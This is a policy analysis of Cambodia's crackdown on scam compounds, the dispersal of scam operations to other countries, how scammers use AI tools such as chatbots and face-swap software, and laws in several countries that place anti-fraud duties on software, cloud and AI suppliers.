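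Khaosod English's *Cambodia vowed to fire officials who failed to stop scam centres* (2026) reports that in March Chhay Sinarith, the minister who runs the campaign, said the authorities had targeted about 250 locations, closed about 200 and hoped to close the rest by the end of April. By late July, Prime Minister Hun Manet was claiming more than 670. Either the government had known about less than half of the sites, or the police had begun counting the flats and hotel rooms into which crews had moved. The second explanation is more likely, because Hun Manet said in the same interview that the syndicates were breaking up into smaller cells.

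Accounts of the August briefing also differ. Euronews reports more than 700 sites cleared, while Thairath Online's *Cambodia Declares Success in Cracking Down on 793 Call Center Gang Sites* (2026) describes raids on 793 suspected locations. The higher figure probably includes raids that found nothing.

Chhay told the diplomats at that briefing that no online scam compounds remained in the country, according to DVB's *Cambodia says no online scam compounds remain, experts skeptical* (2026). Five weeks earlier, Chhay (2026) had acknowledged "more work ahead" in an article filed with the US register of foreign agents. The August claim covers only compounds and large-scale operations, and the government warned that gangs were shifting to smaller, hidden premises.

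### Why Amnesty counted 24

Amnesty had confirmed 86 scam compounds in Cambodia by the end of April 2026, up from 53 in its June 2025 report. It found evidence that the authorities had intervened at 24 of them, or 28 percent, during the campaign. At seven more, it found mass escapes or releases with no police reported at the scene.

Amnesty's count of 86 covers every compound it has confirmed since 2022, including some that had closed, although The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026) describes them as operating in April. The rise from 53 to 86 reflects 33 newly identified sites and isn't evidence that the industry grew by 60 percent during a crackdown.

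The government and Amnesty also counted differently. The government counts its own raids, which can target any suspected office or casino. Amnesty started with places where survivors, witnesses and rescue groups had reported captivity or other abuse, visited 75 of the 86, and then searched news reports, videos and testimony for signs of a police visit. It accepts that the authorities probably went to more compounds than it could verify, so 24 is a minimum. Its research ended in April, so the fair comparison is with the 250 cases the government claimed at that time, not the 700 it claimed in August.

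Both counts could therefore be accurate if police raided 250 places and only 24 of them were on Amnesty's list. That would be a poor result for the campaign, because the list includes some of the country's best-known compounds. The government could settle the matter by publishing the addresses it raided. Amnesty sent the government the exact locations on its list on 30 April and had received no answer when the report came out in June. Chhay then called the findings "selective, one-sided".

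A raid does not necessarily close a compound either. On 22 July 2025 police arrested 149 foreigners at a site in the mountains of Mondulkiri province. Amnesty's analysis of press photographs suggests that police entered only two sections of the site. Two captives, from Venezuela and Colombia, later recognised people in those photographs, but they had been held in a third section and saw no police. Three survivors from another compound, on Bokor mountain, said they were held until November, three months after police came.

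### Warnings, escorts and casino plans

Eight survivors told Amnesty that guards or managers had moved them because the police were coming. One was a young East African woman whom Amnesty calls Winta. Early in 2026, managers drove her and other captives from a compound near the Vietnamese border to one near Poipet, on the other side of the country. Another survivor said a car with military number plates led the way.

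The warnings alone are weak evidence of corruption. The government had publicly promised to eliminate the compounds by April, so a manager could have expected a raid without an informant. The military escort is stronger evidence, though gangs can obtain false plates, and Amnesty describes the collusion as probable rather than proven.

Other evidence suggests that some places were safer for operators than others. In July 2025, witnesses saw buses leaving Mango 2, a well-known compound, and around the same time residents saw buses queuing outside a large site in Prey Veng province. A guard from Mango 2 posted pictures from the Prey Veng site on 21 July. Eight people held in Prey Veng said police came regularly, to drink coffee or to remove bodies. Amnesty found no sign of an investigation there before January 2026.

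In December 2025 and January 2026, Cambodia's gambling regulator approved plans for 16 casinos on sites where Amnesty had identified scam compounds. By June the government had revoked 25 casino licences, but Amnesty reported that none of the casinos it named had lost theirs. If both statements are right, the regulator penalised other casinos and left these open.

### Inside the captured compounds at O'Smach

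The Thai army's occupation of O'Smach gave reporters access to two compounds that their operators had left in a hurry. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border* (Wu, 2026) describes one of them, the O'Smach Resort, a 197-acre site owned by Ly Yong Phat, the politician whom the United States sanctioned in 2024. It was unclear whether he also owned the newer buildings. Of the 157 buildings, 29 housed scam companies' offices, and most of the others were dormitories, flats and villas. Thai officers estimated that at least 10,000 people had lived there.

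One 24-page script on a desk described "Mila", a wealthy trader in gold options whose husband had died of leukaemia when their daughter was a baby. It included childhood memories of bullying and a move to South Africa.

Reuters reporters visited the other site, Royal Hill, in early 2026. According to DVB's *Scammers’ abandoned compound exposes brutality and banality of fraud* (2026), the site had rooms built to look like police offices in Singapore and Australia and a bank in Vietnam. The reporters phoned a 73-year-old Japanese man whose details they had found in a file. He confirmed that a caller posing as his electricity company had obtained personal information from him, but no money.

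Royal Hill's management leased space to several gangs for thousands of dollars a month, and some had fallen behind on the rent. A notebook entry from October 2025 recorded a day when calls met "only abuse and scam answers". These papers suggest that not every compound was rich, although one bad day and a few late payments don't show how the businesses did overall.

Thailand was at war with Cambodia when it took O'Smach, and it chose what to show the press. Cambodia maintains that Royal Hill was a hotel. The Japanese man's confirmation makes that hard to believe, because he had no stake in the border dispute.

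Neither report mentions AI. The Mila script and the mock police offices show that these gangs still relied on written personas and stage sets in late 2025. They are weak evidence of whether workers also used chatbots, because the reporters described papers and rooms rather than the contents of computers, where chatbot use would appear.

### The software on show in Phnom Penh

On 22 September 2026, police in Phnom Penh let journalists try AI image-manipulation software after an operation against scam centres in the city, according to the caption of an Associated Press photograph in *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread* (Le, 2026). The caption does not name the program or the people who used it, or indicate whether it swapped faces during live calls or only edited still pictures.

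Even so, it is a rare case of police displaying an AI tool after such an operation. Most evidence about AI in the compounds comes from survivors, software sellers and AI companies. Cambodian police probably have much more evidence, because they seized 687 phones and 60 computers in one Phnom Penh raid in March. An inventory of the AI programs on such machines would help investigators elsewhere trace the sellers.

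### Hotels, flats and other countries

Le cites police reports, experts and job advertisements suggesting that the bosses, most of them Chinese or Taiwanese, moved quickly into hotels, restaurants and flats in Cambodia and to other countries. She lists Myanmar, Vietnam, Timor-Leste, Pakistan, Georgia, Croatia and Nigeria. Arrests show that a group had started work in a country, but an advertisement for a job in Pakistan shows only that somebody wanted to operate there.

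By May 2026, Sri Lankan police had arrested more than 1,000 foreigners that year over alleged cybercrime, most of them from China, Vietnam and India. Authorities and researchers attributed the rise to Chinese syndicates leaving Cambodia and Myanmar for Sri Lanka's relaxed visa rules, good telecommunications and weak cybercrime enforcement. The nationalities fit that explanation, but the total covers all alleged cybercrime, so some of those arrested may never have worked in a compound.

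The link to Cambodia is much clearer in Vietnam. In October, police in Thanh Hoa province charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese over romance scams run from a hotel that the group had rented since June. The group had brought its equipment and data from Cambodia. It avoided hiring or scamming Vietnamese people, presumably because a local complaint would have brought the police sooner.

Police estimate that the Thanh Hoa group took 50 billion dong, or nearly $2 million. Over three or four months, that is $190 to $250 a day for each of the 88, while USIP assumed $350 a day for a compound worker. The group may have been less productive after the move, or police may not have found all of its victims.

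Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese anti-scam investigator, told Le that most scammers who moved to Vietnam run small operations and use what they learned in Cambodia. They can buy money laundering, stolen data and scripts from Chinese businesses on Telegram, and second-hand phones and computers anywhere. He estimated that a team of 15 could start for less than $4,000. At USIP's figure of $350 per worker per day, the team would earn that back in a day, so a raid that takes only its equipment barely hurts it.

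### Nearly 5,000 job advertisements

For his report *Cutting the Grass, not the Root*, Cambodian security analyst Moses Ngeth studied 4,991 job advertisements posted in Telegram channels between 2023 and 2026. The jobs range from ones that need no experience to technical roles. Ngeth told Le that "the scams follow you home", meaning that operations often move to their workers' own countries.

In late October 2026, two months after the government's announcement, an advertisement in a channel for jobs in Cambodia offered $4,000 to $5,000 a month for what sounded like modelling work in Pakistan. According to Ngeth's analysis, such advertisements recruit people, usually attractive women, to make video calls in romance scams. The shift ran from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m., which is noon to midnight in New York, so the targets were probably American. The same recruiter wanted a "real model" in Vietnam for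 romance scams aimed at Europeans, and another model in Malaysia.

Job advertisements are useful because recruiters write them for applicants, not for the police or the press. They are poor evidence of numbers, since one recruiter can post the same job many times and an advertisement doesn't show that anyone took the job.

Humanity Research Consultancy has also seen more people advertise themselves, with CVs that list the scam teams they have managed, the languages they speak and the markets they have targeted. Recruits increasingly seem to apply voluntarily, out of poverty or for the pay. It is hard to hold people captive in a hotel, so small teams may need willing workers. If so, dispersal could reduce forced labour without reducing fraud.

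### Does AI make small teams workable?

Hun Manet told Bloomberg that "technology has allowed them to work in a decentralised manner", but he did not say the technology was AI. No published case shows a small team using AI to replace a compound's staff. The argument that AI makes such teams workable is inferred from what the tools can do.

A team of 15 cannot recruit speakers of many languages, as a big compound could. The Thanh Hoa group targeted people in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United States, India and China, but the 88 foreigners included no Japanese or Koreans. Some of the accused may speak those languages, but the group more likely used machine translation. The Poipet users whom OpenAI banned relied on a single chatbot for translation, forged documents, recruitment posters and payroll, and a small team has to do the same jobs with fewer people.

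Other explanations do not depend on AI. Hieu points to Telegram suppliers who sell laundering, data and scripts as services. Extra phones also let each worker reach more people by running many accounts by hand. In the March raid in Phnom Penh, police detained 49 people and seized 687 phones, about 14 per person.

The timing also suggests that AI did not cause the dispersal. Workers were using ChatGPT every day by early 2025, when compounds were still growing. Operators split up after the raids and air strikes began, so enforcement is the more likely trigger, though AI may have made it easier to operate in small groups.

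Hieu's $4,000 budget limits which tools a new team could use. Haotian's software with a custom face would take more than 60 percent of it, before the cost of a gaming computer, and one month of the performer in the Pakistan advertisement would use up all of it. A typical new team would therefore probably start with text from a free chatbot and add video after its first successes, or hire a performer by the call. Police could test this by comparing the software on machines from small sites with what they found in the large compounds.

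### The workers left behind

The government counted 241,888 people who left Cambodia voluntarily between mid-January and 19 April 2026, and some 290,000 by June. The June figure is nearly three times USIP's estimate of 100,000 scam workers in the country. Many of those who left probably had other jobs, though the estimate may instead have been far too low. The authorities had threatened landlords who failed to report foreign tenants, which would have frightened ordinary migrants too.

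Many of those who came out of the compounds had no passport or money. In April, Cambodia had one shelter that accepted them, with room for 100 people, and cuts to American aid had weakened the charities that might have helped. Amnesty interviewed 73 survivors from 16 countries. All of them met the international definition of trafficking victims, but the authorities had not recognised any of them as victims. Some had to borrow money to pay fines for overstaying their visas.

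The information minister, Neth Pheaktra, said that officials had screened everyone and protected the victims. Amnesty's sample probably over-represents people the screening missed, because those who received help had less need to contact a rescue group. But a working system would be unlikely to miss all 73. One Ugandan survivor said that police arrived at his compound, screened nobody and told people to leave or face arrest.

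Stranded workers are also a supply of trained labour. Julia Dickson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told Bloomberg that some end up in another compound, often against their will. Ugandan survivors told Humanity Research Consultancy that Chinese bosses had offered indebted returnees large joining bonuses to work in Madagascar. Paying for shelter and flights home would therefore also make it harder for the gangs to rebuild.

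### Who went to court

By late August 2026, more than 3,400 suspects from 29 countries were in custody awaiting trial, about one in nine of those arrested. The authorities had deported almost twice as many people as they had arrested, so they must have deported many they never treated as suspects. Some of those people could have identified managers in court, but prosecutors will now have trouble finding these witnesses.

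The arrests included 15 senior officials and law enforcement officers, about one in every 2,000 people arrested. This partly answers a question Khaosod English raised in June about whether anyone had been punished under the order's threat to dismiss officials. Cambodia also arrested the tycoon Ly Kuong in January, on accusations that included money laundering and illegal recruitment, after the BBC had linked him to several compounds.

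He is an exception. The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) reported in October that there had been hardly any arrests of the well-connected people whom the United States has linked to the fraud. Mark Taylor, a consultant who worked for the American aid agency in Cambodia, told Le that the government had closed buildings and arrested forced labourers but had spared most of the bosses.

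Chhay says in The Star's *‘The masterminds are abroad’* (2026) that the organisers operate far beyond the reach of local police. This is partly true, since most of the bosses are foreigners and many have left. But the landlords, casino owners and officers who sold warnings are probably mostly still in Cambodia, and landlords can't move property such as a 197-acre resort abroad.

Cambodian authorities have frozen more than $300 million in bank accounts since July 2025, according to The Star's *Cambodia freezes RM1.2bil linked to online scams* (2026). USIP's method would put the takings of Cambodian compounds at nearly $13 billion a year, so the frozen money is about 2 percent of their estimated takings over the same 14 months. The accounts may be more useful as evidence, because prosecutors could use bank records to identify the Cambodians who collected the rent.

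## Laws that put duties on software, cloud and telecom suppliers

Cambodian police can arrest a landlord in Poipet, but the company that sells his tenants software or server space is usually in another country, where it may have no duty to check its customers. The Stimson Center argues that the core problem with scams is poor enforcement, not a lack of laws. That is convincing for trafficking, which every member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations has made a crime, but less so for AI suppliers. Among the main scam-prevention rules of China, Britain, the European Union, Australia and Singapore, only a Chinese draft would put a general duty on AI providers to look for crime.

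### China's draft law

The Ministry of Public Security's draft Network Crime Prevention and Control Law (*网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）*, 2026) covers nearly every kind of company that scam operations depend on, including phone companies, banks, web hosts, app stores and AI services. In a note published with the draft, the ministry argues that punishing individual frauds after they happen has not contained fraud, and that police often lack a clear legal basis for acting against suppliers.

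The draft makes it an offence to provide ordinary services to someone the supplier knows is committing crimes online. These services include internet access, cloud services, rented computing power, hosting, software development, advertising and payment processing. The draft does not define how the authorities would prove that knowledge.

The draft would regulate some software regardless of what the seller knows. Anyone who sells a tool for controlling many online accounts or devices at once, as several of 007TG's products did, would have to register it with the authorities and record the real identity of each buyer and user. The draft would also ban tools that switch internet addresses or collect text-message verification codes in bulk. Provincial police and the telecom authorities could together add other tools to the registration list or the ban list, so they could require sellers of live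 face-swapping software to register without a new law.

The draft would require AI providers to detect and block criminal use of their services, report it to the police and keep records. A Chinese provider such as DeepSeek would have to report a scam network, while OpenAI decides for itself when to do so. Companies that offer interfaces for calling data would also have to authenticate their users and watch for illegal calls, which probably covers model APIs. The draft does not mention downloadable models, so it is unclear whether a developer that only publishes a model's weights would have any of these duties.

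The authorities could fine a provider that neglects its duties up to 5 million yuan (about $725,000) in serious cases, and could suspend its business or revoke its licence. A large company would fear losing its licence much more than the fine. Sellers of banned or unregistered tools would face fines of up to ten times their illegal income and up to 15 days' detention. Fraud victims could sue a supplier whose failures contributed to their losses.

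The draft would apply to Chinese citizens overseas and to foreign companies that serve users in China, if they harm Chinese interests or people. Regulators could block a foreign service that supports cybercrime. Police could freeze the assets of foreigners who defraud people in China, including companies and property bought with the proceeds, and courts could confiscate them. Chinese citizens convicted of cross-border offences could lose the right to leave the country for six months to three years after their sentence, which would keep some managers from going straight back to a compound.

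These powers would still miss some important suppliers, such as a Malaysian company that sold software only to compounds in Cambodia, because it would not be serving users in China. If that company bought cloud services from a Chinese provider, as HiSeven did from Alibaba Cloud, the authorities could at least hold the provider to its own duties.

The draft is not close to becoming law. It was a backup item in the legislature's annual plans from 2021 to 2025, according to NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People’s Republic of China*. The legislature's standing committee, which would pass it, does not list it in its 2026 plan (*全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划*, 2026), although the plan leaves room to add laws on matters such as national security. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported that the cabinet said in May it was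 preparing to submit the bill. However, *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* (魏, 2026) does not include it among the bills for the committee's next session at the end of October.

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) objects that vague offences such as "disrupting online order" would let the government punish legitimate speech. AI providers would have to act against "rumours" as well as crime, and network operators would have to help the police decrypt data. Police could also blacklist people from opening phone or bank accounts, with no clear way to get off the list.

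Nie (2026), in *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*, criticises the draft for banning privacy tools based on what they do rather than what the seller intends. Such a ban is effective against a company like 007TG, which would say that it sold office software and knew nothing about fraud, but it is equally effective against someone who sells a tool for hiding a dissident's location. A narrower law could require registration only for tools that run accounts in bulk, where the loss of privacy is smaller.

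### Platforms, banks and phone companies

Other governments have mostly put duties on the companies that carry a scam to its target or move the money. In Britain, the Online Safety Act already requires social media and similar services to prevent and remove fraudulent posts by their users, as a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026). The largest social media and search services will have separate duties for paid advertisements, but these are not yet in force.

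In July, the British regulator Ofcom (2026) published a draft code of nearly 40 measures for those duties. Platforms would have to ban accounts that post scam advertisements, check that advertisers work for the companies they claim to represent, and confirm that anyone advertising investments is legally allowed to. They would also have to test their own AI tools for making advertisements. Ofcom will make its final decisions in 2027, and Parliament must then approve the code. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater.

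Checks on investment advertisers could have helped people like the Sawyers, whose losses began with a pension advertisement, but they would not stop scams that begin with a text that seems meant for someone else. The code also does not cover the model that translated the conversation, because OpenAI's part in such a scam involves no post or advertisement.

The British government's fraud strategy of March 2026 avoids sweeping new obligations and relies largely on voluntary cooperation, The Record reported. It includes a national system for tracing scam calls, planned for early 2028. The system might identify the carriers that bring calls from scam compounds into Britain, but it would not cover calls made entirely within an app.

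A government-commissioned review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher, published in July, went further. It proposed a criminal offence for online platforms that fail to prevent fraud and a levy on digital and communications companies to pay for enforcement (Simmons & Simmons, *The Fisher Fraud report*, 2026). Large companies can already commit an offence by failing to prevent fraud, but only when an employee, agent or other associate commits the fraud for the company's benefit. A scammer who pays for a ChatGPT account is not OpenAI's associate. Fisher's offence would drop that requirement, but it would cover only services on which users encounter each other's content, so most AI providers would still fall outside it. The government has promised only to consider his recommendations.

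In November 2025, European Union negotiators agreed on payment rules that could require an online platform to repay banks that refund fraud victims, if the platform knew about the fraudulent content and left it up. This gives banks a reason to report scams quickly and platforms a reason to act on the reports.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, requires companies in designated sectors to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams. The government chose banks, phone companies and digital platforms as the first sectors. It could in principle add AI or cloud providers without rewriting the law.

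Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, requires a bank to cover a phishing victim's loss if the bank neglected its duties. If the bank met its duties and the phone company did not, the phone company pays. The framework excludes payments that the victim authorised, so it does not help victims of romance-baiting, who send the money themselves.

| Place | Rules | Companies with duties | Are AI providers covered? | Main financial consequence |
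|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Draft cybercrime law | Telecom, finance and internet services | Yes | Fine of up to 5 million yuan |
| Britain | Online Safety Act and draft advertising code | Social media and search services | Only platforms' own AI advertising tools | £18 million or 10 percent of global revenue |
| European Union | Agreed payment rules | Banks, payment firms and online platforms | No | Repaying banks for refunds |
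| Australia | Scams Prevention Framework | Banks, phone companies and digital platforms | No, unless designated | Fines that can exceed A$50 million |
| Singapore | Shared Responsibility Framework | Banks and phone companies | No | The victim's loss |

### The voluntary approach in the United States

The United States asks companies to help, but they can decline without penalty. Jeanine Pirro, the federal prosecutor who leads the Scam Center Strike Force, told a conference that industry "must be ready, willing and able" to stop fraud when someone detects it, the Associated Press reported. A U.S. law would reach more of the compounds' suppliers than a British or Australian one, because OpenAI, Google, Starlink and several of the carriers in AP's inquiry are American.

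Voluntary cooperation is fast, and cooperation with the Strike Force disrupted 1.4 million accounts in May 2026. It also lets companies be frank. If OpenAI faced fines for every scam network it overlooked, its published cases would become evidence against it, and it might publish less. A law could reduce this risk by protecting companies that report abuse promptly. Fisher proposes a similar legal framework for Britain that would set out when companies may share fraud data with each other and the police.

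At least one American bill would raise the penalties for fraud committed with AI. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in November 2025, is aimed at fraudsters rather than suppliers. Its higher penalties are unlikely to deter a manager in Myanmar who already risks decades in an American prison.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 covers AI providers and bans conduct that sounds much like romance-baiting. Nobody may sell or use an AI system that deliberately manipulates or deceives people into a decision they would not otherwise have made, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans systems that harmfully exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. These bans have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

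The Act extends to companies outside the EU if people inside it receive the system's output. On paper, a scam compound in Myanmar therefore breaks the Act when it uses a chatbot to feign romance with someone in Italy. But its operators are already committing fraud and expect to avoid prison, so the threat of a regulator's fine adds little deterrence.

A reseller such as KT is a better target, since it has a product and a brand to protect. But KT could argue that its software only translates and that the worker does the deceiving. A regulator would need evidence that deception was the system's purpose or its effect. A fully automated chatbot sold for courting victims would be a much easier case.

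The transparency duties have a similar gap. The Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. When a worker pastes a victim's message into ChatGPT, the worker is the one dealing with the AI and already knows what it is, while the victim receives the reply from a human. The duty does apply if the reseller's software answers victims directly, and a reseller that instructed the model to pose as a person would be breaking it.

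People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the images or recordings are artificial, but fraudsters will not do so. Providers must also mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it. A video app could use these marks to warn the person on the other end of a call, but only if the seller of the face-swapping software complies, and Haotian, an anonymous seller, has little reason to.

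The Act is therefore most useful against established companies. European regulators could, for example, pursue a hosting company or AI developer that openly sold a companion chatbot designed to get money from lonely people.

### How a seller could be convicted

British law lets prosecutors pursue the seller of a fraud tool even if they never find the fraudster. *Making or supplying articles for use in frauds*, section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006, makes it a crime to supply an article knowing that it is designed or adapted for fraud, or intending it to be used for fraud. "Article" includes computer programs. The maximum sentence is ten years. The official notes to the *Fraud Act 2006* (2006) give the example of a device with no honest purpose that makes an electricity meter malfunction.

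Two recent cases involved software of that kind. Zak Coyne ran LabHost, a subscription service that helped fraudsters trick people into giving away their details. He was jailed for eight and a half years in April 2025, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who created ‘one-stop shop for phishing’ jailed*. Ollie Holman, a student who sold more than a thousand phishing kits, was jailed for seven years that July. According to UK Finance, his kits copied the websites of banks, charities and government bodies, and one reproduced a charity's donation page.

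Both men pleaded guilty, so neither case tested how a jury would judge a seller who denied knowing. A fake donation page is strong evidence by itself, but translation and face-swap software have honest uses, so a prosecutor would have to rely more on how the seller built and marketed the product.

Haotian's messages to scam bosses and its advertising for defeating selfie checks would help a prosecutor considerably. The case against KT would be weaker, because its invented testimonials show that it deceived buyers, but not that it intended them to defraud others. Investigators would want to look for support chats in which a customer explained why he needed the software, or requests for features that only a scam operation would use.

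Coyne and Holman also admitted encouraging or assisting crime, an offence that can apply to someone who sells an ordinary product believing that the buyer will commit a crime with it. It would fit a reseller of lawful software whose sales staff know that the buyer manages a scam compound.

Britain requires less proof to convict suppliers of hacking tools than suppliers of fraud tools. According to UNODC's *3A Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in offence*, it is a crime to supply a tool "believing that it is likely" to be used for hacking. Applying the same test to fraud tools would make it easier to convict KT's sellers. It would also worry every maker of translation or bulk-messaging software, since any popular product is likely to have some fraudulent users. Fisher considered the Fraud Act broadly fit for purpose, and the existing test seems adequate for sellers who advertise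 to criminals. For companies that only ignore misuse, fines and duties to check customers are probably more suitable than prison.

None of this would make OpenAI or InsightFace criminally liable for a scam committed with their models. The companies did not design the models for fraud, and knowing in general that some users are criminals is not the same as intending to help them.

### The UN convention

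A British court can try Haotian's owners only if they are in Britain, and evidence against them may be in Cambodia, Singapore and the United States. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is meant to help with both problems. Countries that join must make computer-related fraud a crime. Those that normally extradite only under a treaty may use the convention as one. A country that refuses to extradite someone because they are its citizen must consider prosecuting them itself.

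This is a limited addition, because the UN's older convention on organised crime has similar extradition rules that already cover many scam syndicates. The new convention also would not have determined whether Chen Zhi went to China or the United States.

Its rules on evidence are more useful. Countries must keep a contact point open at all hours, and can ask one another to preserve data quickly and hand it over. These powers apply to any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, not only to cybercrime. Police could use them to have a cloud company preserve a reseller's customer records before the reseller deletes them.

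Human rights groups object mainly to that breadth. Each country decides which crimes carry a four-year sentence, so a government could ask for data on a critic whom it has charged with a speech offence. A country can refuse a request that it believes is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, but much depends on how closely its officials examine the request. The convention also leaves most safeguards to national law, which is weakest in some of the countries with the worst surveillance records.

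The convention takes effect only after 40 countries ratify it. CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment* links the Chinese draft to China's "accession" in October 2025, but that was the month the convention opened for signature, and a signature alone does not bind a country to its terms. The United States did not sign at the opening ceremony. Without US participation, the convention would not give other governments new access to records held by OpenAI, Google or the American carriers.

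### Identity checks for API and cloud customers

Most of these laws assume that a supplier can find out who its customers are, as banks have had to do for decades. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers do the same. Including resellers matters because checking only the reseller, such as KT, would not reveal who its customers are.

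China's draft is much stricter. People would have to give their real identity to rent a server, register a web address or open an online account. Companies would have to limit how many accounts one person can hold and recheck any account with abnormal activity. A customer who lost service after a failed recheck could ask the company to review the decision, a protection that the police blacklist lacks.

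The cost of checking customers depends on how many a company checks. Suppose a check costs $1 and one new customer in 10,000 is a scammer. A provider that checked everyone would spend $10,000 for each scammer it encountered, and some scammers would still pass. Checking only customers who buy API access in large volumes would cost far less, and removing a scammer among them can disrupt a whole compound. But it would miss scam workers who copy and paste text into free chatbot accounts.

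Universal identity checks also reduce privacy in a way that is hard to justify for a chatbot. People ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their governments, and a record that ties each question to a passport would be useful to an abusive state or a blackmailer. Human Rights Watch makes this argument about anonymity in China, where real-name registration already lets the authorities identify people who comment online. A breach would also give fraudsters more real identities to use.

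Scam compounds are unusually well equipped to pass identity checks. They can buy stolen documents and hire performers to complete the checks in person. They also hold hundreds of captives whose passports the managers have taken. A manager could open an account with a worker's passport and force the worker to take the selfie, so both the document and the face would be real.

Checks on businesses are harder to defeat in this way because a company has to explain what it does. A provider could ask a reseller for its registration, its owners, its main markets and examples of its customers. KT would probably have failed on registration alone, but HiSeven would have passed easily, so providers would still need to monitor how such customers use the service.

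A captive's passport could become useful evidence. If a family has reported a young man missing after he left for a job in Bangkok, and someone then uses his passport to open a cloud account, the police would have a reason to ask the provider who pays for the account and where the user connects from. But they would learn of the account only if the provider checked its customers against lists of missing people, and that would give the police a new way to search everyone else.
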